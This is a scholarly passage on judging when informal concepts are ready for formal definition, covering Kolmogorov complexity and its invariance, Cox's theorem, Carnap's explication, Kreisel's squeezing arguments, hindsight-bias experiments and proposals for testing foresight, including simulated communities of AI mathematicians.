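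Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each avoided this problem by accepting only computer programs as descriptions, which they could do because computability already had a definition. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x.

Different machines can have different shortest programs, so the definition seems to depend on an arbitrary choice. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. First, number all the possible machines. Let U be a universal machine that reads e zeros followed by a 1 as an instruction to run the rest of its program on machine number e. If q is the shortest program that prints x on that machine, then e zeros, a 1 and q will print x on U. So

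K_U(x) ≤ K_e(x) + e + 1

The extra e + 1 bits depend on which machine U is imitating but not on x. If V is another universal machine that can imitate each machine with a fixed number of extra bits, the inequality also holds with U and V swapped. K_U(x) and K_V(x) therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages LISP and Python. The constant is roughly the length of a program in one language that runs programs written in the other.

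Solomonoff submitted his paper in 1962 and published it in 1964. Kolmogorov announced some of his ideas in 1963 and published them in 1965, the year Chaitin submitted his first two papers. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff credit all three with finding the theorem independently, although Solomonoff gave only an informal proof. They compare this with the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry, and recall that János Bolyai's father said such things appear in different places when the time is ripe, like violets in early spring.

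### When the constant matters

Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for *War and Peace*, his example, but it leaves the complexity of a 20-bit string almost completely undetermined.

The theorem also doesn't limit how large the constant can be. Müller shows this in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* with a machine that has the results of a million coin tosses built in. The machine prints them when its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. The first machine is therefore also universal, but the million random digits have a complexity of 1 on it and almost certainly about a million on the ordinary one. The invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million.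 *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any string, some machine makes its complexity minimal.

Müller tried to remove the constant by giving less weight to unnatural machines. The rigged machine needs only one extra digit per program to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs a million to imitate the rigged one. He therefore considered a random walk from each universal machine to others it can imitate, hoping to weight each machine by its long-run frequency in the walk. He proved that no such frequencies exist when the walk includes all machines. He argued that other attempts would also fail, because renaming a universal machine's outputs by a computable rule produces another universal machine that is equally suitable as the standard.

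Invariance can also disappear when people build a new concept on Kolmogorov complexity. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it would collect across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The choice of universal machine determines which environments count as simple, so it also affects an agent's score.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of universal machine can determine how AIXI behaves. They constructed a machine that gives great weight to an environment where the agent receives normal rewards as long as it follows a fixed policy, and no reward ever again once it departs from that policy. An AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy unless the policy's expected reward is close to zero, so it never discovers whether the punishment is real.

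Bad initial assumptions cause Solomonoff's method of prediction to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts. But intelligence scores can depend heavily on the machine used to define them. That machine can be chosen so that AIXI scores close to the minimum, or so that any given computable policy scores close to the maximum.

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This seemed to support AIXI as a formal account of ideal behavior. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. So the earlier theorem, though true, didn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

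### Cox's derivation of probability

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common sense about belief. He represented the credibility of V given U by a real number and made two main assumptions:

- The credibility of "not V" depends only on the credibility of V. For probabilities, the rule is 1 − x.
- The credibility of "V and W" depends only on the credibility of V and the credibility of W given V. For probabilities, the rule F(x, y) is xy.

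Cox also assumed that both rules are smooth functions. He concluded that any such measure of credibility is a probability or a rescaling of one, such as odds. In 1988 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called this result the "strongest argument" for using standard probability theory.

In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, Halpern (1999) found a measure of credibility on just 12 possible outcomes that satisfies Cox's assumptions but can't be rescaled into a probability. Cox's proof requires that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) for all numbers x, y and z. The equation must hold when the three numbers come from a chain of four events, each contained in the one before, because we can then calculate the credibility of the last event given the first in two ways. But 12 outcomes provide only finitely many chains, so the equation need not hold for all numbers.

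Halpern slightly changed an ordinary probability distribution. In his example, F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 and F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, as in ordinary multiplication. If the associativity equation held for 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, then F(3/5, 5/19) would equal F(3/11, 11/19). Halpern moved a small amount of weight, δ, so that F(3/5, 5/19) is (3 − δ)/19 while F(3/11, 11/19) is still 3/19. Cox's two assumptions allow this because 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never come from a single chain of nested events.

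Halpern had written that Cox overlooked the need for this equation. Later that year, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), he acknowledged that Cox had explicitly assumed it in 1946. Halpern thought this made the theorem less convincing, since Cox had shown that the equation and smoothness together force F to be multiplication on some scale, so most of the conclusion was already in the assumption.

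In 1994, the mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof without assuming the equation directly. He instead assumed that chains of events provide triples arbitrarily close to any three numbers between 0 and 1, which is impossible with finitely many outcomes. He admitted the assumption wasn't very appealing. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) lists several other repairs, including one whose assumptions make the theorem trivial to prove.

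Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, found a more attractive list of four requirements. He doesn't assume that degrees of plausibility are numbers, or even that we can always compare them. One requirement is that irrelevant information makes no difference. Information is irrelevant if it shares no basic statement with the question or with what we already know. He proved from these requirements that the plausibility of a claim must be the fraction of possible cases in which it is true, counting only the cases that fit what we know.

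Under the requirement about irrelevant information, we can learn from past cases only if we already have information that connects them to the next one. Suppose we have seen 99 ravens and all were black. "Raven 1 is black" and "raven 100 is black" are different basic statements, so on Van Horn's rule the probability that raven 100 is black is still 1/2. Van Horn accepts this and holds that any information connecting the ravens belongs among the premises. Carnap had considered the same way of assigning probabilities and rejected it.

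### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. It is also the only rule that meets the requirements that Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Efficiency means that the players who contribute share the whole gain and the others get nothing. Symmetry means that renaming the players doesn't change anyone's share, and linearity means that the shares from two games add up. Under this rule, if Ann can earn $10 alone, Bob can earn $20 alone and together they can earn $60, Ann gets $25 and Bob gets $35. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that such requirements need to hold only for games built from parts of the game in question, rather than for every possible game. Others have derived the same rule without assuming linearity. This makes its uniqueness more convincing than that of entropy,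 because it depends less on one particular list of axioms.

### When these theorems arrive

Uniqueness and invariance theorems usually appear too late to predict a formalization. Shannon published his uniqueness theorem in the same paper as his definition of entropy, and the invariance theorem appeared together with Kolmogorov complexity. Cox's argument came 13 years after Kolmogorov's axioms for probability. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, Shannon had to do much of the formalizing before he could state his requirements. His first requirement already assumes that uncertainty depends only on probabilities, an assumption Hartley hadn't made.

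These theorems could still help researchers decide whether to accept a definition, but problems with their proofs may go unnoticed for decades. Cox's theorem had been in print for 48 years before Paris pointed out problems with its proof.

Partial results can come earlier. The first half of Shannon's proof, which deals with equally likely events, uses only what was available in 1928. By then Nyquist and Hartley had arrived at the logarithm, and Hartley's argument from the length of messages was close to a proof that no other function would work. Every member of Rényi's family also gives log₂ n for n equally likely events. An observer in 1928 could therefore have known that this case was settled, twenty years before Shannon settled the general one, but it gave little indication of how to treat unequal probabilities.

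Researchers can also prove that two rival definitions agree on a restricted class of cases while they are still choosing between them. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, presented his algorithmic measure alongside two older ones, one that counts possibilities and Shannon's, which uses probabilities. Kolmogorov's measure applies to a single string and Shannon's to a random source, but the two agree on average. *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) states that the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a random source's output is asymptotically equal to its entropy. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, both are about 469,000 bits. This agreement doesn't extend to individual strings, where the choice of machine still matters.

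Impossibility results can come earliest, because they may need only a failed definition. Ackermann's proof that primitive recursion was too narrow, for example, came eight years before the definitions of computability.

An impossibility result is harder to interpret when nobody yet knows whether a good definition exists. Leike and Hutter's result may mean that researchers need to find a natural universal machine, which Müller's argument suggests they can't do. It may instead mean that they need to define intelligence in a way that doesn't depend on one.

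## Arguments that a formal definition fits the informal concept

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one definition meets a list of formal requirements, but not that the requirements describe the concept people started with. Philosophers have two main ways of judging whether a definition fits the informal concept. Rudolf Carnap treated a formal definition as a replacement for the old concept and asked whether it was a good one. Georg Kreisel, a logician, tried to prove that a definition covers exactly the cases the informal concept already covered. Both had finished definitions in mind, but parts of each method also work before a definition is finished.

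### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. In 1950 he listed four requirements for the new concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. All four are matters of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, and simplicity matters only when concepts do equally well on the other three.

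One of Carnap's examples is warmth. People first sort things into warm and not warm, then learn to say that one thing is warmer than another, and finally give temperatures in degrees. Temperature is more exact than "warm", because people with good thermometers will agree on whether a bath is at 40°C. It is similar to warmth but not the same. On a winter day a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in laws. For example, a gas's volume at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature. Simplicity is a reason to prefer Thomson's second temperature scale to his first. Both put things in the same order of warmth, but on the first scale the gas law would need an exponential.

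Carnap permitted "considerable differences" between the old concept and the new one. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept was more useful to them. Carnap also thought that exactness depends on the task (De Benedetto, 2023) and that people should clarify the old concept with examples before replacing it. For instance, Alfred Tarski's definition of truth applies to "true sentence", not "true friend".

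Skipping this clarification can lead to paradoxes, such as one that follows from two obvious-sounding principles about evidence. The first is that if a theory implies an observation that wasn't already certain, making the observation confirms the theory. The second is that whatever confirms a theory also confirms everything the theory implies. The theory that it is raining in Paris and the Moon is made of cheese implies that it is raining in Paris, so by the first principle, observing rain in Paris confirms the theory. The theory also implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so by the second principle, observing rain in Paris confirms that too. Carl Hempel published a paradox of this kind in 1945.

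Carnap's solution was to separate two meanings of "evidence E confirms theory H":

- E makes H probable: P(H given E) is above some threshold, such as 90%.
- E makes H more probable than it was: P(H given E) is greater than P(H).

A medical test that raises the chance of a disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease only in the second sense, because it makes the disease more probable but still unlikely. The argument about the Moon fails because its first principle is true only if "confirm" means "make more probable", and its second only if "confirm" means "make highly probable". Carnap himself confused the two meanings in parts of his 1950 book.

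### Similarity against fruitfulness

Similarity and fruitfulness seem to conflict, because we can learn something new from a formal concept only if it differs somehow from the informal one. In 1942 C. H. Langford described the same difficulty for philosophical analysis, which apparently can't be both correct and informative.

Carnap avoided the difficulty by not requiring the formal concept to match the informal one perfectly. In 1963 Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, and that they disappear when people state them exactly. This is true of the paradox about the Moon. For other problems, someone still has to show that the new concept serves the purpose of the old one, and Carnap said little about how to do this.

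A fruitful formal definition sometimes fits the informal concept poorly. Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if a program can solve it in at most about nᵏ steps, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. The definition is fruitful partly because a feasible program that calls another feasible program as a subroutine is still feasible. But a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as feasible, even though no computer could finish running it on an input of even 10 symbols.

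Computability suggests that a definition can agree with every earlier judgment about a concept and still be fruitful, by letting people prove things they couldn't prove before. As far as anyone can tell, the recursive functions are exactly the ones that mathematicians had called calculable, and the definition allowed Church and Turing to prove that Hilbert's decision problem has no solution.

Most of Carnap's requirements help little in predicting a formalization. No one can judge exactness or simplicity until there is a definition, and fruitfulness, which mattered most to Carnap, appears only after people have used the definition. Clarifying the informal concept can come earlier, but it consists largely of collecting examples.

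### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel's best-known argument, which he published in full in 1967, concerns logical validity. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true in all structures, whatever objects it is about and whatever its nonlogical words mean. The modern definition requires truth only in *models*, which are structures whose objects form a set. Some collections, such as that of all sets, are too large to be sets. So a sentence might conceivably be true in every model but false of the universe of sets, and it would then meet the modern definition without being valid in the informal sense.

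Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, set out his argument in three steps:

1. If the rules of first-order logic lead to a sentence, the sentence is intuitively valid. The axioms are true in all structures, and each rule leads from valid sentences to valid sentences.
2. If a sentence is intuitively valid, it is true in all models, because models are structures.
3. If a sentence is true in all models, the rules lead to it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

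Each of the three conditions implies the next, and the last implies the first, so the same sentences meet all three. The argument "squeezes" the informal concept between two formal ones. In particular, any sentence that is true in every model has a proof, and is therefore also true of the universe of sets.

The third step works because we can search systematically for a way to make a sentence false. To make "if everything is red, then something is red" false, everything would have to be red and nothing red, so object 1 would have to be both red and not red. The search ends in this contradiction, and its record can be turned into a proof. By contrast, "if something is red, then everything is red" is false in a model where object 1 is red and object 2 is not. For harder sentences, the search branches. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the whole search is finite and yields a proof. If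 some branch never reaches a contradiction, it describes a model in which the sentence is false, and the objects of that model can be natural numbers.

The second step therefore needs only a much weaker necessary condition, that a valid sentence is true in all models whose objects are natural numbers. This is very hard to deny. Paul Bernays showed that we can even restrict these models to relations definable in the language of arithmetic. But the argument fails if we allow only computable relations, because some sentences that are true in all of those models have no proof.

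Critics objected that "true in all structures" is too vague to appear in a proof. Kreisel answered that logicians had recognized Gottlob Frege's rules as valid when they had forgotten Bernard Bolzano's earlier definition of consequence, so they must have had a usable concept without a definition. He wrote that people learned more about intuitive validity, which he denoted *Val*, by relating it to the formal concepts, but "that doesn't mean that *Val* was vague before".

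Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, thinks a squeezing argument can begin only after some informal tidying. Ordinary ideas about validity don't settle whether a contradiction implies everything, or whether "the cup contains water" implies "the cup contains H₂O". Logicians first have to choose one strand of those ideas, such as truth in all structures, which is still informal but settles both questions. This seems right, and it limits what Kreisel proved. As Stephen Read observed in 1994, people who prefer a different logic can run the same argument for their own rules if they have a completeness theorem, so we can't use the argument to choose between logics.

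Sometimes no completeness theorem is available. Second-order logic adds "for all properties" to first-order logic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no mechanical set of rules generates exactly the second-order sentences that are true in all models. One second-order sentence is true in all models if and only if the continuum hypothesis holds, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory don't settle. An abstract from the University of Bucharest (2024) describes a similar obstacle for Dag Prawitz's account of validity, which is based on proofs instead of models. A uniform completeness theorem is impossible for this account, so the speaker offers only a tentative squeezing argument.

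### Squeezing computability

For computability, the sufficient condition is easy to find, because everyone agrees that a person could calculate any recursive function, given enough time and paper. The necessary condition is harder. Turing's machines use a tape of fixed shape, but people doing long calculations insert extra pages and throw old ones away. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, therefore uses a much looser description of a procedure, which Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii had developed in the 1950s:

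- It uses finitely many symbols, written in cells.
- Each cell has links to a limited number of other cells, but the network can have any shape.
- Each step changes only a patch of limited size, although it can replace the cells and links as well as the symbols.
- The next patch is within a limited number of links of the last one.
- A finite list of instructions determines what happens at each step.

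The limits, such as the size of the patch one step can rewrite, can be as large as we like, provided they stay fixed while the procedure runs.

Even so, any function that such a procedure computes is recursive. A patch of limited size can contain only finitely many arrangements of symbols and links, so a finite table can describe every possible step. If we give each state of the network a code number, the rest of the proof needs only primitive recursion and one unlimited search, as in Kleene's theorem. Church had assumed that single steps are recursive, but here that follows from the limits on each step.

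The disputed premise is that every calculable function has a procedure of this kind. Smith defends it by asking which condition a genuine procedure could break. He justifies the limits with Turing's arguments about what a person can see and remember. The limits can grow, as long as they grow no faster than some primitive recursive function of the input and the number of steps.

This defense is convincing if "calculable" means that someone with fixed, limited abilities could follow the steps. Someone who wants to know what any physical device could compute might reject the premise being defended, and someone who thinks a calculation must finish in a reasonable time would reject the easy premise. Smith accepts that these people are using different concepts. His argument applies only after people have agreed to ignore limits on time and paper but not on attention.

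### Is the link to the informal concept mathematical?

Smith regards his argument as a proof. In a 2016 email discussion of squeezing arguments in general, Timothy Chow maintained that only the reasoning about formal concepts is mathematical, not the step connecting them to an informal one. Heck (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, replied that mathematicians had proved facts about continuity long before anyone defined it rigorously. Smith also notes that textbooks present it as a theorem that some calculable functions aren't primitive recursive, although "calculable" is an informal word.

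Heck and Smith are right about what mathematicians do, but reasoning about a concept that nobody has defined exactly is risky. Cauchy did so in his proof about polyhedra, and counterexamples began to appear within two years. A computer could check the third step of Kreisel's argument or Smith's, but not the first two. Squeezing is safer than claiming outright that a definition and a concept coincide, because each of those two steps makes a claim in only one direction, which lets its author choose a condition that is as safe as possible.

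Wilfrid Hodges raised a different doubt in 2009. He thought nobody could verify that Turing's analysis captures a concept people had before it, because work like Turing's "has a power of creating intuitions", and people who have read it can no longer consult their earlier idea of calculation.

Records from before 1936 give partial evidence of what people meant by "calculable" before Turing defined it. Hilbert's decision problem already set no limit on time, and mathematicians agreed about many examples of calculable functions. But the picture of a person with limited memory and attention came from Turing, and he may be partly responsible for how natural it now seems. That influence wouldn't have troubled Carnap, who wanted better concepts and didn't think a vague concept had one correct replacement. It matters to anyone who treats later agreement as evidence of what people meant earlier.

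### Watching the gap before there is a definition

Researchers can look for the two formal conditions in a squeezing argument early, because neither has to define the concept. They can choose one condition that is clearly sufficient and one that is clearly necessary, and watch whether the cases in between become fewer.

Having a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for a concept shows little by itself. Smith points out that a man over seven feet is certainly tall and that a tall man is certainly over five feet, but that this gets us no closer to an exact definition of "tall". The concept doesn't settle which heights in between count as tall. Viruses have similarly been a borderline case of life for more than a century.

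Logical validity is the most encouraging case. Frege published rules for logic in 1879, and in 1921 Post proved completeness for the part of logic that uses only words such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1928 Hilbert and Ackermann described universal validity informally and asked whether the rules for first-order logic were complete. Gödel proved in 1929 that they were. Dean and Kurokawa think that the modern definition of truth in a model may not have appeared in print until 1956. So an observer in 1928 could have seen a proof for part of logic and a precise question about the rest, well before the definition took its final form.

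The same observer would have learned less about computability. The sufficient condition was about to widen from primitive recursion to λ-definability, but nobody had a persuasive necessary condition until Turing's analysis in 1936, and by then the definitions had already been proposed. No squeezing argument has succeeded for temperature or feasible computation, yet both definitions have lasted. The lack of a narrowing gap between necessary and sufficient conditions is therefore weak evidence that a problem isn't ready to be formalized.

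A gap can also appear to narrow because people quietly changed the concept, as Baltzer did when he wanted another name for solids that broke Euler's formula. To guard against this, researchers could write down both conditions and a list of difficult cases at the start, and collect verdicts from people who haven't seen the conditions. They could then count how many cases leave the gap because of each new result, and how many leave only because someone changed a verdict.

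A narrowing gap is probably a better sign that a concept is ready to be formalized than practical demand or available mathematics, because it measures progress on the concept itself. But the evidence comes mainly from logical validity, a case people remember because the gap closed. Nobody seems to have counted the concepts whose gap narrowed for a while and then stayed open.

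## Experiments on hindsight and ways to test foresight

Anyone who searches the history of science for signs that a problem was ready to be formalized already knows which problems people later formalized. Hindsight bias could make the signs look clearer than they were at the time. Many psychology experiments have measured this bias, and it is probably real, though smaller and less dependable than its reputation suggests.

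### Readers who knew the outcome

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. One group of students estimated the probabilities of four outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that told each group a different outcome had occurred.

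| Outcome | Estimate by readers told nothing | Estimate by readers told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. Readers who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled the odds.

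The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a scale of one to seven. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, readers told of a British victory rated this fact 5.8 on average, and readers told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. This result is relevant to signs of ripeness because a historian of a successful formalization also has to decide which earlier circumstances mattered.

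Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the outcome.

Slovic and Fischhoff found a similar effect for scientific results in *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all participants read how an experiment worked, but only some learned its result. Those who did found the result less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. When Slovic and Fischhoff had people consider how the research could have turned out otherwise, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

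### How large is the bias?

Psychologists often report such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If *d* is 0.4 and the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 66% of those who don't.

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) reports close replications of one experiment from each of the two classic papers. FORRT's replication catalog lists the effect size for the replication of Fischhoff's second experiment as *d* = 0.60, with 890 participants (*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*), and for the replication of Slovic and Fischhoff as *d* = 0.40, with 608 participants.

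Reviews of the wider literature find somewhat smaller effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. The effect was larger for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events and case histories. Studies that tried to reduce the bias found effects about as large as the others, so imagining other outcomes may not be a reliable remedy. An earlier review of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991), reports a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35.

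In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. All their comparisons combined gave a *d* of only 0.12. FORRT lists a second failed replication, but its description is so similar that it may be the same study.

Munnich and colleagues also found little bias when they gave summaries of four psychology studies to 112 online workers and 166 students. But they asked all participants to explain how each study could have come out differently before rating how surprising its result was. They suspect that this removed the bias. If they are right, Slovic and Fischhoff's remedy worked in their experiment.

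Some of what these experiments measure may also be reasonable learning. A reader who hears that the Gurkhas won has reason to think that mountains matter more in war than the reader had supposed. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people who showed the bias also became better at estimating new cases. Such learning can justify changing one's view of mountains, but misremembering one's earlier view is still an error.

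### From students to historians

A historian spends years with the sources and usually knows of many false starts, while Fischhoff's students spent less than half an hour with a questionnaire. The students also judged single outcomes from a list of four, but a historian of computability judges decades of work across a whole field and has to work out what the alternatives were.

Expertise might weaken the bias, and Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that its size depends on how familiar people are with the task. But there is little evidence on professionals. Fischhoff's later report *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* argues that professional students of the past also exaggerate predictability, and draws partly on historians' comments about their craft. R. H. Tawney, for instance, accused historians of "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

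Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes, found contrary evidence when they asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed afterwards. Researchers who had registered their plans in advance, which should limit hindsight bias, gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. But the researchers weren't randomly assigned to register their plans, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

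We can still estimate how a bias as large as the one Fischhoff found would affect a sign that a problem is ready to be formalized. Suppose such a sign was present in 40% of successes and 40% of failures, so it has no predictive value. If knowing about a success doubles the odds that a historian sees the sign, the historian will see it in 57% of successes and 40% of failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4 instead of 1. If knowing about a failure also halves the odds, the historian will see the sign in only 25% of failures, and the ratio rises to 2.3.

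A bias of this size could therefore make a useless sign look moderately useful. It probably misleads people less than studying only successes does, but none of these experiments measured that second effect.

### Stent's premature discoveries

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed a test for roughly the opposite of ripeness. He called a discovery *premature* if people can't connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was the finding by Oswald Avery and two colleagues in 1944 that DNA can carry a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Many biochemists then believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order. Such a molecule couldn't store much information, so in Stent's view geneticists didn't know what to do with the finding.

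One objection is that historians assign this label afterwards, to discoveries that people first neglected and later accepted. Avery's case also shows how much judgment the label requires. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff read the 1944 paper, turned his laboratory to DNA, and by 1950 had found that the proportions of its four units differ between species. He evidently saw how to connect the discovery to chemistry he could do, so whether the steps were simple seems to depend on who is judging.

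Stent anticipated the objection and named two claims that were premature when he wrote. One was that animals could acquire memories from molecules taken from the brains of trained animals, and the other was that extrasensory perception exists. He thought neither could be connected to what biologists knew about the nervous system. People can therefore apply his test in advance. But neither claim has since won general acceptance, so the test picks out claims that are probably wrong as well as true claims made too early.

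Stent was also describing discoveries that had already been made. To apply his idea to a vague problem, someone would have to list the missing steps between the informal concept and existing mathematics. Felix Klein came close to doing this in 1908, when he stated a requirement that a theory of infinitesimals would have to meet.

### Dated statements

Klein's requirement is useful evidence because he published it long before Robinson's theory. People's later memories of what they expected are less trustworthy. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened,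 and lower for events they thought hadn't.

Other statements with known dates from the history of formalization include Hilbert's call for axioms of probability in 1900 and the hopeful forecast for machine translation in 1954. But a few examples can't show how good such judgments usually are, because people tend to quote the predictions that turned out wise or foolish.

A fairer test would begin with a fixed body of text, such as every presidential address to certain mathematical societies between 1880 and 1930. Two readers would separately extract each claim that a notion was or wasn't ready for an exact definition, and other people would then look up what happened. Many claims would probably be too vague to use, because statements such as "the time is not yet ripe" include no date by which to judge them.

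### Hiding the outcome

Another design would follow Fischhoff in using readers who don't know the outcome. Researchers could assemble files on old problems, end each file at a certain date, and ask the readers to judge which signs were present and how likely the problem was to get a lasting definition. About half the files should cover failures, and the readers shouldn't know the proportion.

Fischhoff chose events familiar enough that people could give sensible answers but obscure enough that nobody would know the outcome. Famous formalizations don't meet the second condition, because any logician who reads a file on Hilbert's decision problem will think of Turing. Disguising the names wouldn't help much. The test would have to use lesser-known problems, perhaps from chemistry or economics, and readers from neighboring fields.

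The choice of documents can also reveal the outcome. Fischhoff took his Gurkha passage from a history whose author knew that the British had won, which may have influenced the choice of details. A safer file would contain only documents written before the cutoff, selected by a rule such as "every article in these two journals that uses the term".

### Scoring forecasts

The strictest test of foresight is to make forecasts about problems that are still open. Psychologists already run such forecasts on whether published findings will replicate. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) did so for classic studies of social psychology and decision making (*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*). Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on 41 studies and used the market to choose which to repeat (*Examining the replicability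 of online experiments selected by a decision market*).

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 25% gets a penalty of 0.5625 if the problem succeeds and 0.0625 if it fails. In the earlier invented example, 10% of vague problems succeed within twenty years and a sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who ignores the sign and always says 10% will have an average penalty of 0.090, compared with 0.083 for someone who says 25% when the sign is present and 5% when it is absent.

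That difference is so small that distinguishing it from luck with reasonable confidence would take roughly 350 problems, and the answers would arrive in twenty years. Replication markets avoid this wait because someone can repeat an experiment within months. Forecasts about formalization could also use nearer events, such as whether anyone will prove two rival definitions equivalent within two years. Such forecasts would be easier to score, but an equivalence result is only a partial substitute for a definition that lasts.

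Forecasts can also influence what they predict. If funders support only the problems that forecasters call ripe, work on the others may fail for lack of money. Funding a few problems at random would help check for this effect.

### A thousand isolated communities

Historians can't rerun the 1930s to see whether someone would have defined computability without Church and Turing. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) propose a similar experiment with AI systems. They imagine a thousand communities of artificial mathematicians, isolated from one another, with different training data, architectures, goals and rules of reasoning. One community might work only by experiment, while another might use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. A separate AI system would then compare the concepts they develop.

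Hadari and Koberda call a concept a *conceptual attractor* if recognizable versions of it keep appearing as the starting conditions change. They suggest that group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, might be one. Other concepts that seem indispensable, perhaps even functions, might be accidents of human history. The experiment would be a controlled version of counting multiples, since the researchers would know exactly what each community had read.

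In one variant, the communities would train only on mathematics available before a chosen date, and the researchers would compare the mathematics they then produced with what people actually did. Telling an existing model to forget later mathematics wouldn't be enough, because what it had learned would still shape its work. Hadari and Koberda also worry that even a carefully dated collection could leak later knowledge, for example through a modern edition of an old paper with footnotes explaining which passages proved important. Libraries may also have been more likely to digitize the work of authors whose ideas succeeded.

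Researchers have already used dated models for a different purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes a 2024 study that simulated political partisans with a language model trained on text from an earlier period, and forecast the arguments they would make in later crises. This is encouraging for the method, but extending familiar political attitudes to a new event is probably much easier than inventing a definition.

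Concepts could also recur because the communities are built alike. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which large groups of people, with no contact between the groups, invented categories for unfamiliar things and arrived at similar systems. Weak biases the participants shared were enough to predict which systems the groups would reach. A thousand communities running on the same kind of neural network might agree for the same reason, so it would be important to vary the architecture as well as what the communities read.

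Hadari and Koberda think translation may be the hardest problem. To compare two communities, someone has to recognize when they have the same concept under different names. Ideally, a conclusion follows from certain premises in one language exactly when its translation follows from the translated premises in the other, and translating a statement there and back gives an equivalent one. Computability would be fairly easy, because one could try to prove that a community's "calculable" functions are the recursive ones. An unfamiliar account of information might be much harder to recognize.

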